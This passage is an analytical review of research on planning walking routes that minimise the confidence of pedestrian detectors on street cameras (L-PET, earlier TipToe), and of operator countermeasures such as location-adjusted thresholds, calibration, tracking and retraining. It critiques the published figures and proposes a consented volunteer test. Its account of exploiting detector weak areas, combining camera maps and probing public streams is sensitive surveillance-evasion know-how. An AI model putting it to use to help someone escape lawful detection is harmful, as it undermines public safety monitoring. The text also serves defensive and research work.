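The sensor researchers first turned open ground into a network of lines halfway between neighbouring sensors, known as a Voronoi diagram, and proved that at least one maximal breach path follows these lines. They labelled each stretch of line with its smallest distance to a sensor. The program then tries a distance, removes every stretch that comes closer than that to a sensor, and checks whether a route remains. It raises the distance if one does and lowers it if not. In their worked example, a route still existed at a distance of 40, and the search ended at 57.

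The same method works on the invented grid. Deleting every pixel above 0.5 removes the whole third column and leaves no route. Deleting only the pixels above 0.6 leaves L-PET's route intact, so the lowest possible maximum along any route is 0.6.

Megerian and colleagues note that the maximal breach path is generally not unique, which is also true of L-PET's paths. They meant the calculation mainly for the sensors' operators, since the path's closest approach to a sensor shows where the network is weakest. In their simulations, adding one sensor at that weakest stretch to a network of 100 randomly placed sensors improved worst-case coverage by about 10%.

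A maximum takes no account of how long someone spends within range. Megerian, Koushanfar and colleagues (2002), in *Exposure in Wireless Sensor Networks*, therefore study exposure, which adds up a sensor's sensitivity along the whole path:

exposure = ∫ sensitivity along the path, with sensitivity = α / dᴷ

Here d is the distance to the sensor, α is a constant for the device, and K usually lies between 1 and 4. With K = 2, a sensor is a quarter as sensitive at 20 metres as at 10, so a detour at 20 metres gives less exposure only if it takes less than four times as long as the route at 10. The path with the lowest total is called the minimal exposure path. On the invented grid, the equivalent is the route with the lowest sum, which goes straight through the 0.8.

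Onel, Onur and colleagues, in *Wireless Sensor Networks for Security*, come closer to what someone avoiding detection would care about, the chance of crossing without being noticed at any point. They divide the ground into a grid and give each point a detection probability p. If detection at one point does not depend on detection at another, then:

chance of passing undetected = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

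Dijkstra's algorithm adds numbers rather than multiplying them, so the researchers give each point a weight of −log(1 − p). The route with the lowest total weight, which they call the weakest breach path, has the highest chance of passing undetected.

This goal can favour a different path from L-PET's. Suppose a short route has three points with detection probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, and a longer one has seven points at 30% each. The longer route has the lower maximum, but the chance of passing undetected is only about 8%, compared with 16% on the short one.

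Shams and colleagues could not simply have used this method instead, because a heatmap holds average confidence scores, not detection probabilities. The multiplication also fails when detections depend on each other. Onel and colleagues space their grid points a metre apart so that they can treat neighbouring points as independent. But two video frames half a second apart show the same person in the same coat, so the detector will tend to find or miss that person in both. Strong dependence would make a long route less risky than the formula suggests.

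The sensor work also shows that an operator can guard against such a path with fewer sensors by accepting more false alarms. In a simulated strip 100 metres long and 10 metres wide, Onel and colleagues needed 45 sensors to cut the intruder's chance of passing undetected to 1% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 30 with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

### How the paths compared

For each heatmap, Shams and colleagues picked 10 random start points and 10 random end points, which make 100 pairs, and connected every pair in three ways:

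- with L-PET
- with a random "direct" path, meaning one with the fewest possible horizontal and vertical steps
- with a random path of random length.

They measured the highest heatmap value on each path and the average value per step. The 17 recordings gave 1,700 paths for each method and detector.

The direct paths move horizontally and vertically, one pixel at a time, rather than in a straight line. If the end point is 300 pixels to the right of the start and 200 pixels below it, every direct path has 500 steps, whether it is a staircase near the diagonal or turns once at the corner. Few pedestrians would walk either one, and still fewer would follow a random path. The experiment doesn't compare L-PET with a straight line or with the routes people took in the footage, so it doesn't measure how much L-PET would improve on an ordinary walk.

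The table gives the averages over all 17 recordings:

| Detector | Highest value: L-PET | Direct | Random | Average value: L-PET | Direct | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| SSD | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
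| RTMDet | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The paper's summary reports reductions of up to 0.09 in the maximum and 0.13 in the average "over direct and random paths", but the 0.13 is correct only for random paths. Compared with direct paths, Faster R-CNN's average fell by 0.07. The other detectors' averages also fell less against direct paths, by between half and two thirds as much as against random ones. The 0.07 is the more useful figure because a direct path is at least a little closer to how people walk.

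The paper's introduction gives reductions of 0.06 and 0.05 for DiffusionDet and 0.08 and 0.09 for RTMDet, but the detailed results show the reverse. For SSD, the introduction gives the reduction in the maximum as 0.06, while a later passage gives it as 0.09. In the table, 0.06 is the reduction relative to random paths and 0.09 is the reduction relative to direct paths.

L-PET had the lowest maximum, as expected, because no path between two points can have a lower one as long as all three methods use the same pixels. The experiment could therefore only measure the size of the difference. The measured difference is probably a little too large, because Shams and colleagues graded each path on the same map they had used to choose it. Some pixels have low values by chance, perhaps because only a few people crossed them, and the search tends to select those pixels. A fairer test would choose the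 path on one recording and grade it on another from the same place in similar light. They do not report such a test, or one in which anybody walked a path.

Random end points could have the opposite effect, because no path can avoid its own start and end. If the start lies on a pixel with a value of 0.85, the maximum along any route will be at least 0.85. L-PET might achieve a larger reduction between two points that both lie in low-confidence areas. The results for a single recording are also less certain than 100 independent paths would make them. Each start point belongs to 10 of the 100 paths, so one unusual point can shift the result noticeably.

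The average per step also counts each pixel equally, however much ground it covers, so it differs from an average over walking time. With the earlier example camera, a metre walked directly away from the pole counts roughly eight times as much at 10 metres as at 35 metres, although both take the same time to walk.

### Large reductions on one street, small ones on another

L-PET's advantage depended heavily on the scene. This table shows how far the highest value fell compared with direct paths, averaged over the recordings of each place:

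| Detector | Shibuya Crossing | Broadway | Castro Street |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| SSD | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| RTMDet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

For all five detectors, L-PET reduced maximum confidence the most on Castro Street. Faster R-CNN's maximum there fell from 0.90 on direct paths to 0.75 with L-PET. The largest reduction in any one recording was in daylight, from 0.90 to 0.70. The paper's text mentions a drop of 0.23, which does not appear in its table. At Shibuya Crossing, L-PET hardly changed the maximum. In one daytime recording, Faster R-CNN's maximum was 0.90 on direct paths and 0.89 with L-PET.

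A likely reason is the shape of the strong areas. A path can go around separate patches, but it has to cross a continuous band between the start and the end, just as every route on the invented grid has to cross the third column. The strong areas at Shibuya may be closer to a band and those on Castro Street closer to patches, but Shams and colleagues do not analyse the maps this way.

Compared with direct paths, L-PET reduced Faster R-CNN's average confidence by 0.06 at Shibuya, 0.09 on Broadway and 0.08 on Castro Street. So the Shibuya paths still had to cross a high-confidence area, but otherwise ran through lower-confidence ones.

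Time of day seems to matter less than the scene. For Faster R-CNN at Shibuya, Shams and colleagues report that maximum confidence fell by 0.03 and average confidence fell by 0.14 compared with random paths, both by day and at night. There were only a few recordings for each time of day, so a modest effect is still possible.

### The earlier version, TipToe

Shams presented the method under another name, TipToe, in the August 2024 DEF CON talk. The talk's summary describes the same goal but reports larger reductions for YOLOv3 at Shibuya Crossing than the 2025 paper does:

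| Source and comparison | Reduction in highest value | Reduction in average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 talk, comparison not stated | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2025 paper, against direct paths | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2025 paper, against random paths | 0.03 | 0.08 |

A favourable recording could explain the first of the talk's figures. In the paper's evening recording, the highest value fell by 0.13 compared with direct paths. But the talk's 0.16 reduction in the average is well above the largest in any of the six Shibuya recordings, which was 0.11 compared with random paths in one of the night recordings.

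The talk may have used different recordings, other random points or an earlier version of the algorithm. Its summary gives none of these details, whereas the paper lists figures for every recording, so the paper's lower figures are the better guide. According to the summary, TipToe also performed similarly in other places and with other detectors, but in the paper, the reduction in the highest confidence value compared with direct paths varies about fivefold between scenes and detectors.

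## Whether a walker on such a path would go undetected

Shams and colleagues write that someone who follows an L-PET path will achieve minimal detection or none at all. Their experiment shows only that average scores are lower along these paths. To conclude that a walker would go undetected, one also has to accept four premises:

1. The scores of earlier pedestrians at a place predict the next walker's score there.
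2. The scores along the path are low enough to fall below the detection threshold.
3. If the detector misses the walker in individual frames, it misses the whole crossing.
4. Only one camera covers the route, and it runs the detector that the walker planned for.

Neither the paper nor the summary of the DEF CON talk reports that anyone physically walked such a path. The evidence for each premise therefore comes from recorded footage and from research into other problems.

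### Whether old scores predict new ones

Shams and colleagues evaluated their paths on the same maps they had used to plan them, so their results do not show how well a map predicts later scores. They could test this better with their existing recordings. For example, three of the six Broadway recordings show the street at night, so they could plan a path using one of these and evaluate it on the other two.

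The scene in front of a fixed camera also changes. *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* (2021) gives the examples of a background that is green in spring and white with snow in winter, the change from day to night, and a camera that someone has moved. The paper argues that a model specialised for narrow conditions is more vulnerable to such changes, while a large enough model trained on pictures from the whole day should cope with nightfall.

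The best evidence that past performance is still informative comes from research on robots that return to the same places. Gurău, Tong and Posner (2016), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested a model of place-by-place performance on 60 km of city driving data and found that considering a place's appearance as well as its location helped. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) proposed two models that give predictions of performance as probabilities. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* describes researchers who collected a pedestrian detector's false alarms at one location and retrained it on them to improve its performance on the next visit, which makes sense only if errors at a place tend to recur.

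These researchers wanted to know how well a detector usually works at a place, but a walker needs to know how it will score them in particular, and their coat and stride may differ from those of the people on the map. The walker could cross the scene once, save the public stream and run the detector on their own image. This would give a more personal prediction, but the walker would appear in the footage one more time.

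### Whether the scores fall below the threshold

With Faster R-CNN, the highest map value averaged 0.71 on L-PET paths and 0.80 on direct ones, both well above a detection threshold of 0.5. With RTMDet, the averages were 0.39 and 0.45, both below it. The choice of route moves the average highest value across the threshold only if the threshold lies between a detector's two averages.

The results for individual recordings show how often this happens at 0.5. The table sorts the 17 recordings by whether the average highest value was above or below that threshold:

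| Detector | Both routes above 0.5 | L-PET below, direct above | Both routes below 0.5 | Too close to call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DiffusionDet | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| SSD | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| RTMDet | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Planning the route brought the average below the threshold in 21 of the 85 combinations of detector and recording. In most of the others, the result depended more on the detector and its threshold than on the route.

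RTMDet's low values are less promising for a walker than they look, because an operator would be unlikely to run it at a threshold of 0.5. The people it correctly detected scored only 0.35 on average, so that threshold would remove most of them wherever they walked. At a threshold of 0.3, even the L-PET average of 0.39 would count as a detection. But lower thresholds bring more false alarms, so an operator may choose a higher one that misses many people. A walker usually cannot find out the threshold.

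The maps contain only averages, so a walker can score above the threshold even where the map value is below it. DiffusionDet's highest value along a path averaged 0.48 with L-PET and 0.56 on direct paths. The true spread of scores is unknown, but if scores at each of those spots followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 42% of boxes at the L-PET spot would score above 0.5, compared with 73% at the direct-path spot. The planned route would help, but the walker would still be taking a considerable risk.

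### From one frame to a whole crossing

At 25 frames per second, a 20-second crossing gives the detector 500 chances to find the walker. If the chance of detection is p in each frame, and the n frames are independent, then:

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the detector has a 20% chance of finding the walker in each frame, its chance of finding them at least once in a second, or 25 frames, is 1 − 0.8²⁵, or 99.6%. For the walker to have a 90% chance of remaining undetected for 500 frames, the chance of detection in each frame could be no higher than about 1 in 4,700.

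One detection may not be enough to trigger anything, since many systems ignore a box that appears in a single frame. The table shows the chance of meeting different requirements, again with a 20% chance in each independent frame:

| Detections required | Within 25 frames | Within 500 frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Two in a row | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Three in a row | 14% | 96% |

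A stricter rule would protect someone who is in view for a second, but not someone who takes 20 seconds to cross.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), however, argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that errors in nearby frames are highly correlated, because detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In their example, a laser-based detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again. The detector probably missed the car because it was distant and its black surface absorbed the laser light. If misses were independent and each had a 5% chance of occurring, three in a row would leave only an 11% probability that the car was still there. Allowing for persistent misses, Motro and Ghosh put the probability at 87.5%. Doing so also improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

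Correlation can greatly reduce the chance of detection over a crossing. An average detection rate of 20% per frame is compatible with all of these situations:

- Everyone has a 20% chance in each independent frame, and the detector finds 99.6% of people within 25 frames.
- Half the people have a 40% chance in each frame and the other half have none, so the detector finds about 50%.
- The detector finds one person in five in every frame and never finds the rest, so it finds 20%.

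Standard miss rates, such as those of Feifel and colleagues, count boxes rather than crossings, so a miss rate of 80% could describe any of these three cases.

However, misses do not always persist. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector misses in one frame but scores at 0.5 or more in the frames just before and after. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) notes that YOLOv3 can detect an object in some consecutive frames and miss it in others. If scores can briefly drop, they can presumably also briefly rise, which would expose a walker. A walker's distance, body angle and background also change along the route, so the last frames differ a lot from the first. The chance of detection over a long crossing is probably well above the chance in a single frame, even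 if it is lower than it would be if the frames were independent.

### Trackers that keep low-scoring boxes

Many video systems use a tracker, which builds up a track for each person. Older trackers usually discarded low-scoring boxes first. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, showed that these boxes are useful when they appear where the tracker expects a person. Their tracker handles each frame as follows:

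1. It divides the detector's boxes into high-scoring and low-scoring ones, by default at 0.6.
2. It predicts where each person it is already following should be now, based on their earlier movement.
3. It matches the high-scoring boxes to these predictions.
4. It tries to match any people left over to the low-scoring boxes, using only the overlap between the box and the predicted position. Appearance is unreliable here, because low-scoring boxes often show people who are blurred or partly hidden.
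5. It starts new tracks from unmatched high-scoring boxes and discards unmatched low-scoring ones as background.

If ByteTrack finds no match for someone, it keeps their track for 30 frames in case they reappear. In one of the paper's examples, a person's detection score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as someone else blocks them from view. A tracker that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 loses this person, but ByteTrack continues to follow them.

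A low-scoring box can continue a track in ByteTrack but can't start one. Someone who scores 0.7 near the start of their route could remain on a track through a long stretch where they score 0.3, while someone who never scores above 0.6 would not get a track at all. This makes L-PET's goal of minimising the highest score more sensible than it might seem from the averages. However, L-PET doesn't account for when the peak occurs, and a peak at the start exposes much more of the crossing than one at the end.

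*ByteTrackV2* (2023) varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 and found that tracking quality changed less with this method than with SORT, an older tracker that discards low-scoring boxes.

Three trackers published in 2026 still use this approach. *Occlusion-Aware SORT* has a separate matching step for low-scoring boxes. *GRACE*, a pedestrian tracker for two overlapping cameras, requires a score of 0.5 to start a track but only 0.3 to continue one. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*, which tracks objects from drones, confirms a new track only after several consecutive matches and deletes it if any of those matches fails.

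*Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) compared many such design choices on three video collections. Matching high-scoring boxes first and then low-scoring ones gave the best overall results on all three. Confirming a track after two frames worked better than waiting for three, and would make it slightly harder for a walker to go undetected.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method from a tracker called BoostTrack that could detect someone whose scores stay low along the whole path. It raises the score of a low-scoring box that is far from everyone the tracker is already following, on the assumption that the box may show a new person. The method slightly reduced overall tracking quality on all three collections, so operators have little reason to use it unless they specifically want to find such people.

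Even a good tracker loses many people who are not trying to avoid it. On HiEve, a collection of complex and often crowded scenes, ByteTrack "mostly lost" 21.6% of people, which usually means it followed them for less than a fifth of their time in view. The figures for six older trackers ranged from 24.1% to 54.6%. These figures cover each person's whole time in view, so they are a better guide than single-frame results to whether a walker would go undetected. However, someone followed for a tenth of that time also counts as mostly lost, so the share who went entirely unnoticed must be smaller.

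Software that works on stored video can also fill in missing boxes between two detections. When Zhang and colleagues did this for gaps of up to 20 frames, the number of missed boxes in their test fell from 9,081 to 7,606. A walker who is detected on both sides of a low-confidence area may therefore gain very little from crossing it.

### Other cameras and unknown detectors

A second camera can remove much of the benefit of a planned path, because a spot far from one camera may be close to another, and a walker side-on to one may be facing the other. If two cameras each have a 60% chance of missing the walker for the whole crossing, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss is 36%. With four such cameras, the chance that all miss is 13%. The real chance that every camera misses is probably higher in both cases, because the same dark coat or poor light can affect all of them.

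A walker who has footage from both cameras could plan for them together. They would convert the maps to a shared ground plan, give each patch of ground the higher of its two values and run the same search. If the cameras run different detectors, the walker would first have to put the scores on a common scale. The highest value on the best path can't be lower than it would be for either camera alone, and it will often be higher. The plan gives no protection from a camera the walker doesn't know about.

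The detector may also differ from the one the walker expects, since a supplier can update it without any visible change to the camera. Some systems use more than one model. *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* describes cascades in which a small specialised model handles most pictures and a larger one is the fallback. In such a system, a low score could cause the larger model to examine the picture, which the walker wants to avoid.

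Many detectors may share some weak areas, because the cause lies in the scene, as with the pole at Shibuya Crossing. A walker who doesn't know the model could run several detectors on the footage and look for places that rank low on all the maps. Shams and colleagues made maps with five detectors but did not measure how much the weak areas overlap or test a path planned with one detector on another, though their data would allow both.

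### A test with real walkers

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Shams and colleagues make. A planned route could lower the chance of detection when a single camera runs a known detector, people's detection scores are often close to the threshold, and the lighting matches the recording used to make the map. Nobody has measured how large the reduction would be.

To measure it, researchers could ask volunteers to walk planned and unplanned routes in front of a fixed camera. They would first map the site from several days of footage, then fix the detector, threshold and tracker before anyone walks. On new days, each volunteer would walk between the same two points by three routes, in random order:

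- the L-PET path
- the route they would normally take
- a detour as long as the L-PET path, chosen without the map.

The detour is needed because L-PET paths can be longer than ordinary ones, which gives the detector more time to find the walker. Volunteers should differ in height and clothing, and some sessions should take place in different light from the mapping. Ground markings or a precise positioning device would show whether the volunteers kept to their routes.

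The main result would be the share of crossings in which the system never reports the walker. The researchers should calculate this twice, counting a report first as any single box above the threshold and then as a confirmed track, since the two results could differ widely. They should also record how long each walker goes undetected. The same video could be used to test other thresholds and detectors, and a second camera would show how much of any benefit from the path is lost when the system has another view.

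If the system detected 95% of crossings on ordinary routes and 85% on planned ones, the test would need about 140 crossings of each kind for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Thirty-five volunteers walking each route four times would provide that number, but repeated walks by one person are not independent, so more volunteers would be better.

Every volunteer would have to consent to the recording. Shams and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board to use their public recordings and restricted access to the footage, but pedestrians at Shibuya Crossing had no chance to agree or refuse. Filming in a closed campus square would avoid recording passers-by, but the square would be emptier than a city street, where other people might hide the walker or force them off the path. A good result in the square would still need checking at a busier site.

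## How operators can strengthen the weak areas

An operator can make the same heatmap that a walker would and use it to find where the detector is weak. Shams and colleagues tested a remedy that changes only how the software treats scores. The detectors reported more people, but much of the gain looks like the effect of a lower threshold, and paths planned to avoid detection kept most of their advantage. Retraining the detector or changing the cameras takes more work, but can also help it detect people it currently draws no box around.

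### Dividing a score by the local average

The Location-Based Adaptive Threshold (L-BAT) compares each score with what is usual at that spot. The operator first makes a heatmap from recorded footage. For every new person box, the program then averages the heatmap values of the pixels inside the box and divides the box's score by the result, with an upper limit of 1:

new score = min(1, score / local average)

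Suppose the detector gives 0.35 to someone at the far end of the street and 0.72 to someone near the camera:

| Person | Score | Local average | New score | Lowest old score that passes a threshold of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far end | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Near the camera | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

With L-BAT, the system also reports the distant person, whom it would otherwise drop. Dividing a box's score by the local average has the same effect as multiplying the threshold by that average, so a box passes whenever its old score is at least 0.5 × the local average (last column).

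Both figures in that column are below 0.5. A local average is almost always below 1, so L-BAT raises nearly every score and effectively lowers the threshold across the whole picture, including the strong areas. The operator could therefore get part of any gain by simply choosing a lower threshold. To isolate the effect of location, one could multiply each new score by the average for the whole scene. If that average were 0.7, the two people would score 0.49 and 0.56, which brings them closer together without raising scores overall. Shams and colleagues do not report trying this.

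L-BAT can't restore a person if the detector produced no box for them, because there is no score to divide. Detection software also often discards boxes below a minimum score before passing on its results, so an operator would have to lower that minimum first.

L-BAT also doesn't check whether a box contains a person. The invented mannequin in the shop window scored 0.35 at a spot with a heatmap value of 0.39. L-BAT would raise its score to 0.90, and a system that used to ignore the mannequin would report it in every frame. The published procedure also counts pixels where the detector has never found anyone as zeros. If half of a box lies on such pixels and the other half averages 0.4, the local average is 0.2, and a box with a score of 0.2 rises to 1. Leaving the zeros out would fix this, but the operator would still need a rule for boxes that lie entirely on such pixels.

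### More detections and more false ones

Shams and colleagues compared each detector with and without L-BAT on their street recordings, counting any box that touched the person or the empty rectangle they had picked in each frame with SSD. The table gives averages over the 17 recordings, first without L-BAT and then with it:

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Area under the curve | Average score of correct boxes |
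| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.79, 0.94 |
| RTMDet | 0.49, 0.93 | 0.11, 0.26 | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.35, 0.77 |
| SSD | 0.18, 0.72 | 0.05, 0.19 | 0.57, 0.77 | 0.37, 0.58 |

The paper's text gives Faster R-CNN's false positive rate with L-BAT as 0.24, but the individual recordings average 0.22.

The area under the curve measures how well the scores separate people from empty ground across all thresholds. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Faster R-CNN's area did not change, which suggests that L-BAT made the detector more likely to report a person without making its scores better at telling people from empty ground.

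The large increases for the other two detectors may have the same explanation. If a system only answers yes or no for each sample, its area is:

area = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

For SSD, this gives 0.565 without L-BAT and 0.765 with it, almost exactly the published values. The scores therefore added almost no information beyond whether a box was present. Since any box touching the chosen person counted, whatever its score, L-BAT could raise the true positive rate only by keeping boxes that the original system had discarded. If that system's minimum score was about 0.3, as the heatmaps suggest, L-BAT would have lowered it to roughly 0.12 for SSD, whose heatmap values averaged 0.39 on random paths. With a fixed minimum of 0.12, SSD might have found just as many people without L-BAT.

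Shams and colleagues do not report that comparison. They conclude that L-BAT improves detection in the weak areas, but they give detection rates only for whole scenes, so the extra detections could have come from anywhere in the picture. They also appear to have tested L-BAT on the recordings that supplied its heatmaps, which would overstate how well it works on recordings from another day.

Using SSD to choose the samples leaves out the people it missed and can also distort the false positive rate. Someone SSD missed could be standing in a rectangle assumed to be empty, and another detector's correct detection of them would be recorded as a false positive. In a crowd, a box around a neighbour could touch the chosen person and count as a correct detection. Crowding may be why Faster R-CNN's false positive rate before L-BAT was 0.24 to 0.38 at Shibuya Crossing but only 0.05 to 0.07 on Castro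 Street.

L-BAT takes little effort to try because it needs no labelled pictures and no retraining, but the operator needs a separate heatmap for each camera, detector and lighting condition. Shams and colleagues add that L-BAT offers no protection against more sophisticated attacks, such as printed patterns designed to fool a detector.

### Planned paths keep most of their advantage

L-BAT's main purpose is to counter L-PET. According to the paper's introduction, L-PET lowers Faster R-CNN's maximum confidence by 0.09 without L-BAT and by 0.0 with it, and lowers the average confidence by 0.13 without L-BAT and by 0.08 with it. The figures with L-BAT compare planned paths with L-BAT on to other paths with it off. An operator would apply L-BAT to everyone, so the fair comparison has it on for all paths. Planned paths then have an average confidence of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for direct paths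 and 0.72 for random ones.

The next table shows how much lower the values on planned paths were than on direct paths, first without L-BAT and then with it:

| Detector | Advantage in highest value | Advantage in average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.08, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| SSD | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| RTMDet | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.03 |

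L-BAT reduced the planned paths' advantage in highest confidence for two detectors, but it did not reduce their advantage in average confidence for any detector. Planned paths still became more exposed in absolute terms. Faster R-CNN's highest confidence on them rose from 0.71 to 0.80, an increase that could expose a walker if the detection threshold lay between those values.

L-BAT divides each score by the average for its location, but it does not flatten the map completely, partly because it caps scores at 1. Suppose two people at a strong spot score 0.95 and 0.85, and two at a weak spot score 0.9 and 0.1. The local averages are 0.9 and 0.5. After L-BAT, the first pair score 1.0 and 0.94, an average of 0.97, while the second pair score 1.0 and 0.2, an average of 0.6. Where scores vary widely, the cap removes much of the increase in the high scores, and the low scores stay low.

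The SSD results show why these path values are a poor measure of protection. L-BAT quadrupled SSD's true positive rate, yet the highest value on planned paths stayed at 0.43. Shams and colleagues suggest that L-PET found other routes through areas that were already weak. Another possibility is that the new detections, most of them with low confidence, held the averages down, because a heatmap leaves out the misses they replaced. Counting detections along the path would be necessary to find out whether L-BAT prevents a pedestrian from evading detection.

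### Calibration by position and size

L-BAT compares a box with other boxes at the same place, right or wrong. Calibration by position compares scores with the share of boxes there that are correct. Küppers and colleagues call a detector calibrated in this sense if:

chance that a box is correct, given its score p, position and size = p

If scores are calibrated for position, 60 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.6 should be correct, both at the edge of the picture and in the middle. In tests of R-FCN, a two-stage detector, the calibration error grew towards the borders of everyday photographs.

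Küppers and colleagues tested several corrections. The simplest sorts boxes into bins by score and position, or by score and size, and replaces each score with the share of correct boxes in its bin. They fitted the corrections on 70% of a labelled collection, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. These are the remaining calibration errors in percentage points with the simplest method:

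| Detector and type of bin | No correction | Correction by score only | Correction by score and position or size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, position | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, size | 18.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| SSD, position | 8.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| SSD, size | 11.4 | 10.7 | 6.5 |

A single correction applied to the whole image removed most of Faster R-CNN's calibration error. Also correcting for position removed at most another half a point, while correcting for box size helped more, especially for SSD. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* later tested newer detectors and found a weaker link between position and calibration error than the first results had suggested. But position could matter much more on a fixed camera, where the left edge of the image always shows the same pole or shop window, than in a collection of photographs, where it shows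 something different each time.

Better-calibrated scores may not help a system find many more people. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, proved that average precision is highest when a detector ranks its boxes by their chance of being correct. If small boxes scoring 0.4 are correct as often as large ones scoring 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly discards the small ones and keeps the large ones. Correcting this bias raised average precision only slightly, from 27.9 to 28.2 for YOLOv3 and from 25.0 to 25.2 for SSD, and lowered it from 41.6 to 41.5 for Faster R-CNN. Gilg and colleagues think that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN may have less of it because they propose regions separately from scoring them. That would fit with L-BAT's failure to improve Faster R-CNN's area under the curve.

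The main work in calibration is labelling which boxes are correct, with enough examples for every part of the picture. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) did not check calibration by position and size because its dataset was too small. Fine bins can also reduce detection performance. In *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, binning by all the box information cut a measure of Faster R-CNN's detection performance from 0.920 to 0.829, while a smoother correction left it at 0.919. Gilg and colleagues avoided new labels by using the detector's own training pictures, but they warn that this corrects only the bias between box sizes and does not make the detector well calibrated.

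Calibration would make scores mean the same thing everywhere. It would lower the mannequin's score, because the boxes around it are wrong. It could also lower the scores of real people in a weak area if many of the boxes there are false, so the operator may still need a lower threshold to detect them.

Operators can also use labels to set the threshold directly. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* uses a labelled set to choose a threshold that meets a desired error rate, and an operator could do this separately for each part of the scene. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) similarly proposes thresholds that vary with distance. It gives the example of a car that measures 200 by 150 pixels at 10 metres but only 25 by 18 at 80 metres.

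These settings can fail when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews research in which recalibration improved scores on images of foggy streets, but the detector still located objects less accurately. It also notes that thresholds tuned under the original conditions don't guarantee a particular miss rate under new ones. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, it is difficult to recalibrate a detector without labels from the new setting. An operator would therefore need labelled footage from both day and night.

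### Training on the camera's own footage

If an operator is going to label footage anyway, retraining may be a better use of it, because a retrained detector can learn to draw boxes where it used to draw none. In the traffic-camera study *BMD-45*, training on matching pictures worked much better than training on an older collection. The difference would probably be smaller for a detector that already works fairly well on the street it watches.

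Labelling 500 frames with 20 people in each takes about 28 hours if an annotator spends 10 seconds per box. The operator would do best to choose many of the frames because they show people in weak areas, since a random sample may contain few clear examples.

A large model can do most of the labelling. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) first trains SAM 3, a large general-purpose image model, on a small set of labelled local pictures. SAM 3 then labels the remaining pictures, and a smaller, faster detector learns from both sets. The local training consistently made SAM 3 more accurate, and helped most where it had started out weak.

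How such a method treats low-scoring boxes matters especially for weak areas. Ordinary training treats everything without a label as background. If the large model gives a distant pedestrian a low score and the method discards that box, the smaller detector learns to treat distant pedestrians as background, and the weak area gets worse. *Adapt, Label, Distill* keeps low-scoring boxes and marks them as uncertain.

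Some methods let a detector learn from its own labels. *Weakly Supervised Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) warns that errors then accumulate, and proposes that a human operator correct the labels while the system is running. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways to use a few labels from a new setting. Using them as ordinary training examples worked more reliably than using them to steer the detector's learning from its own labels, and it is also simpler for a street operator to do.

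Operators can also train the detector to perform more evenly across the picture. Zheng and colleagues treat the gap in performance between the centre and the border as an imbalance in the training data, like having many cars and few bicycles, and developed a training method that reduces it. An operator could apply the same idea to a real scene by giving more weight in training to people in the areas where the detector misses the most.

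Retraining makes the old heatmap useless to a walker, at least until they work out how the new detector behaves. It does not remove every weak area, because a person almost wholly hidden by a pole is hard for even a well-trained detector to detect. The operator should also keep footage from other days for testing, since a detector trained on one sunny week in June may do well on that week but badly in November.

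### Moving and adding cameras

The first step in detecting distant people is to analyse the pictures at the resolution the camera already records. Venkat and Anjali's detector lost a distant walker almost completely when they shrank the pictures too far. Doubling the width of the analysed picture roughly quadruples the computing work, but an operator can reduce the extra work by using full resolution only for the far end of the scene, where detection is weak.

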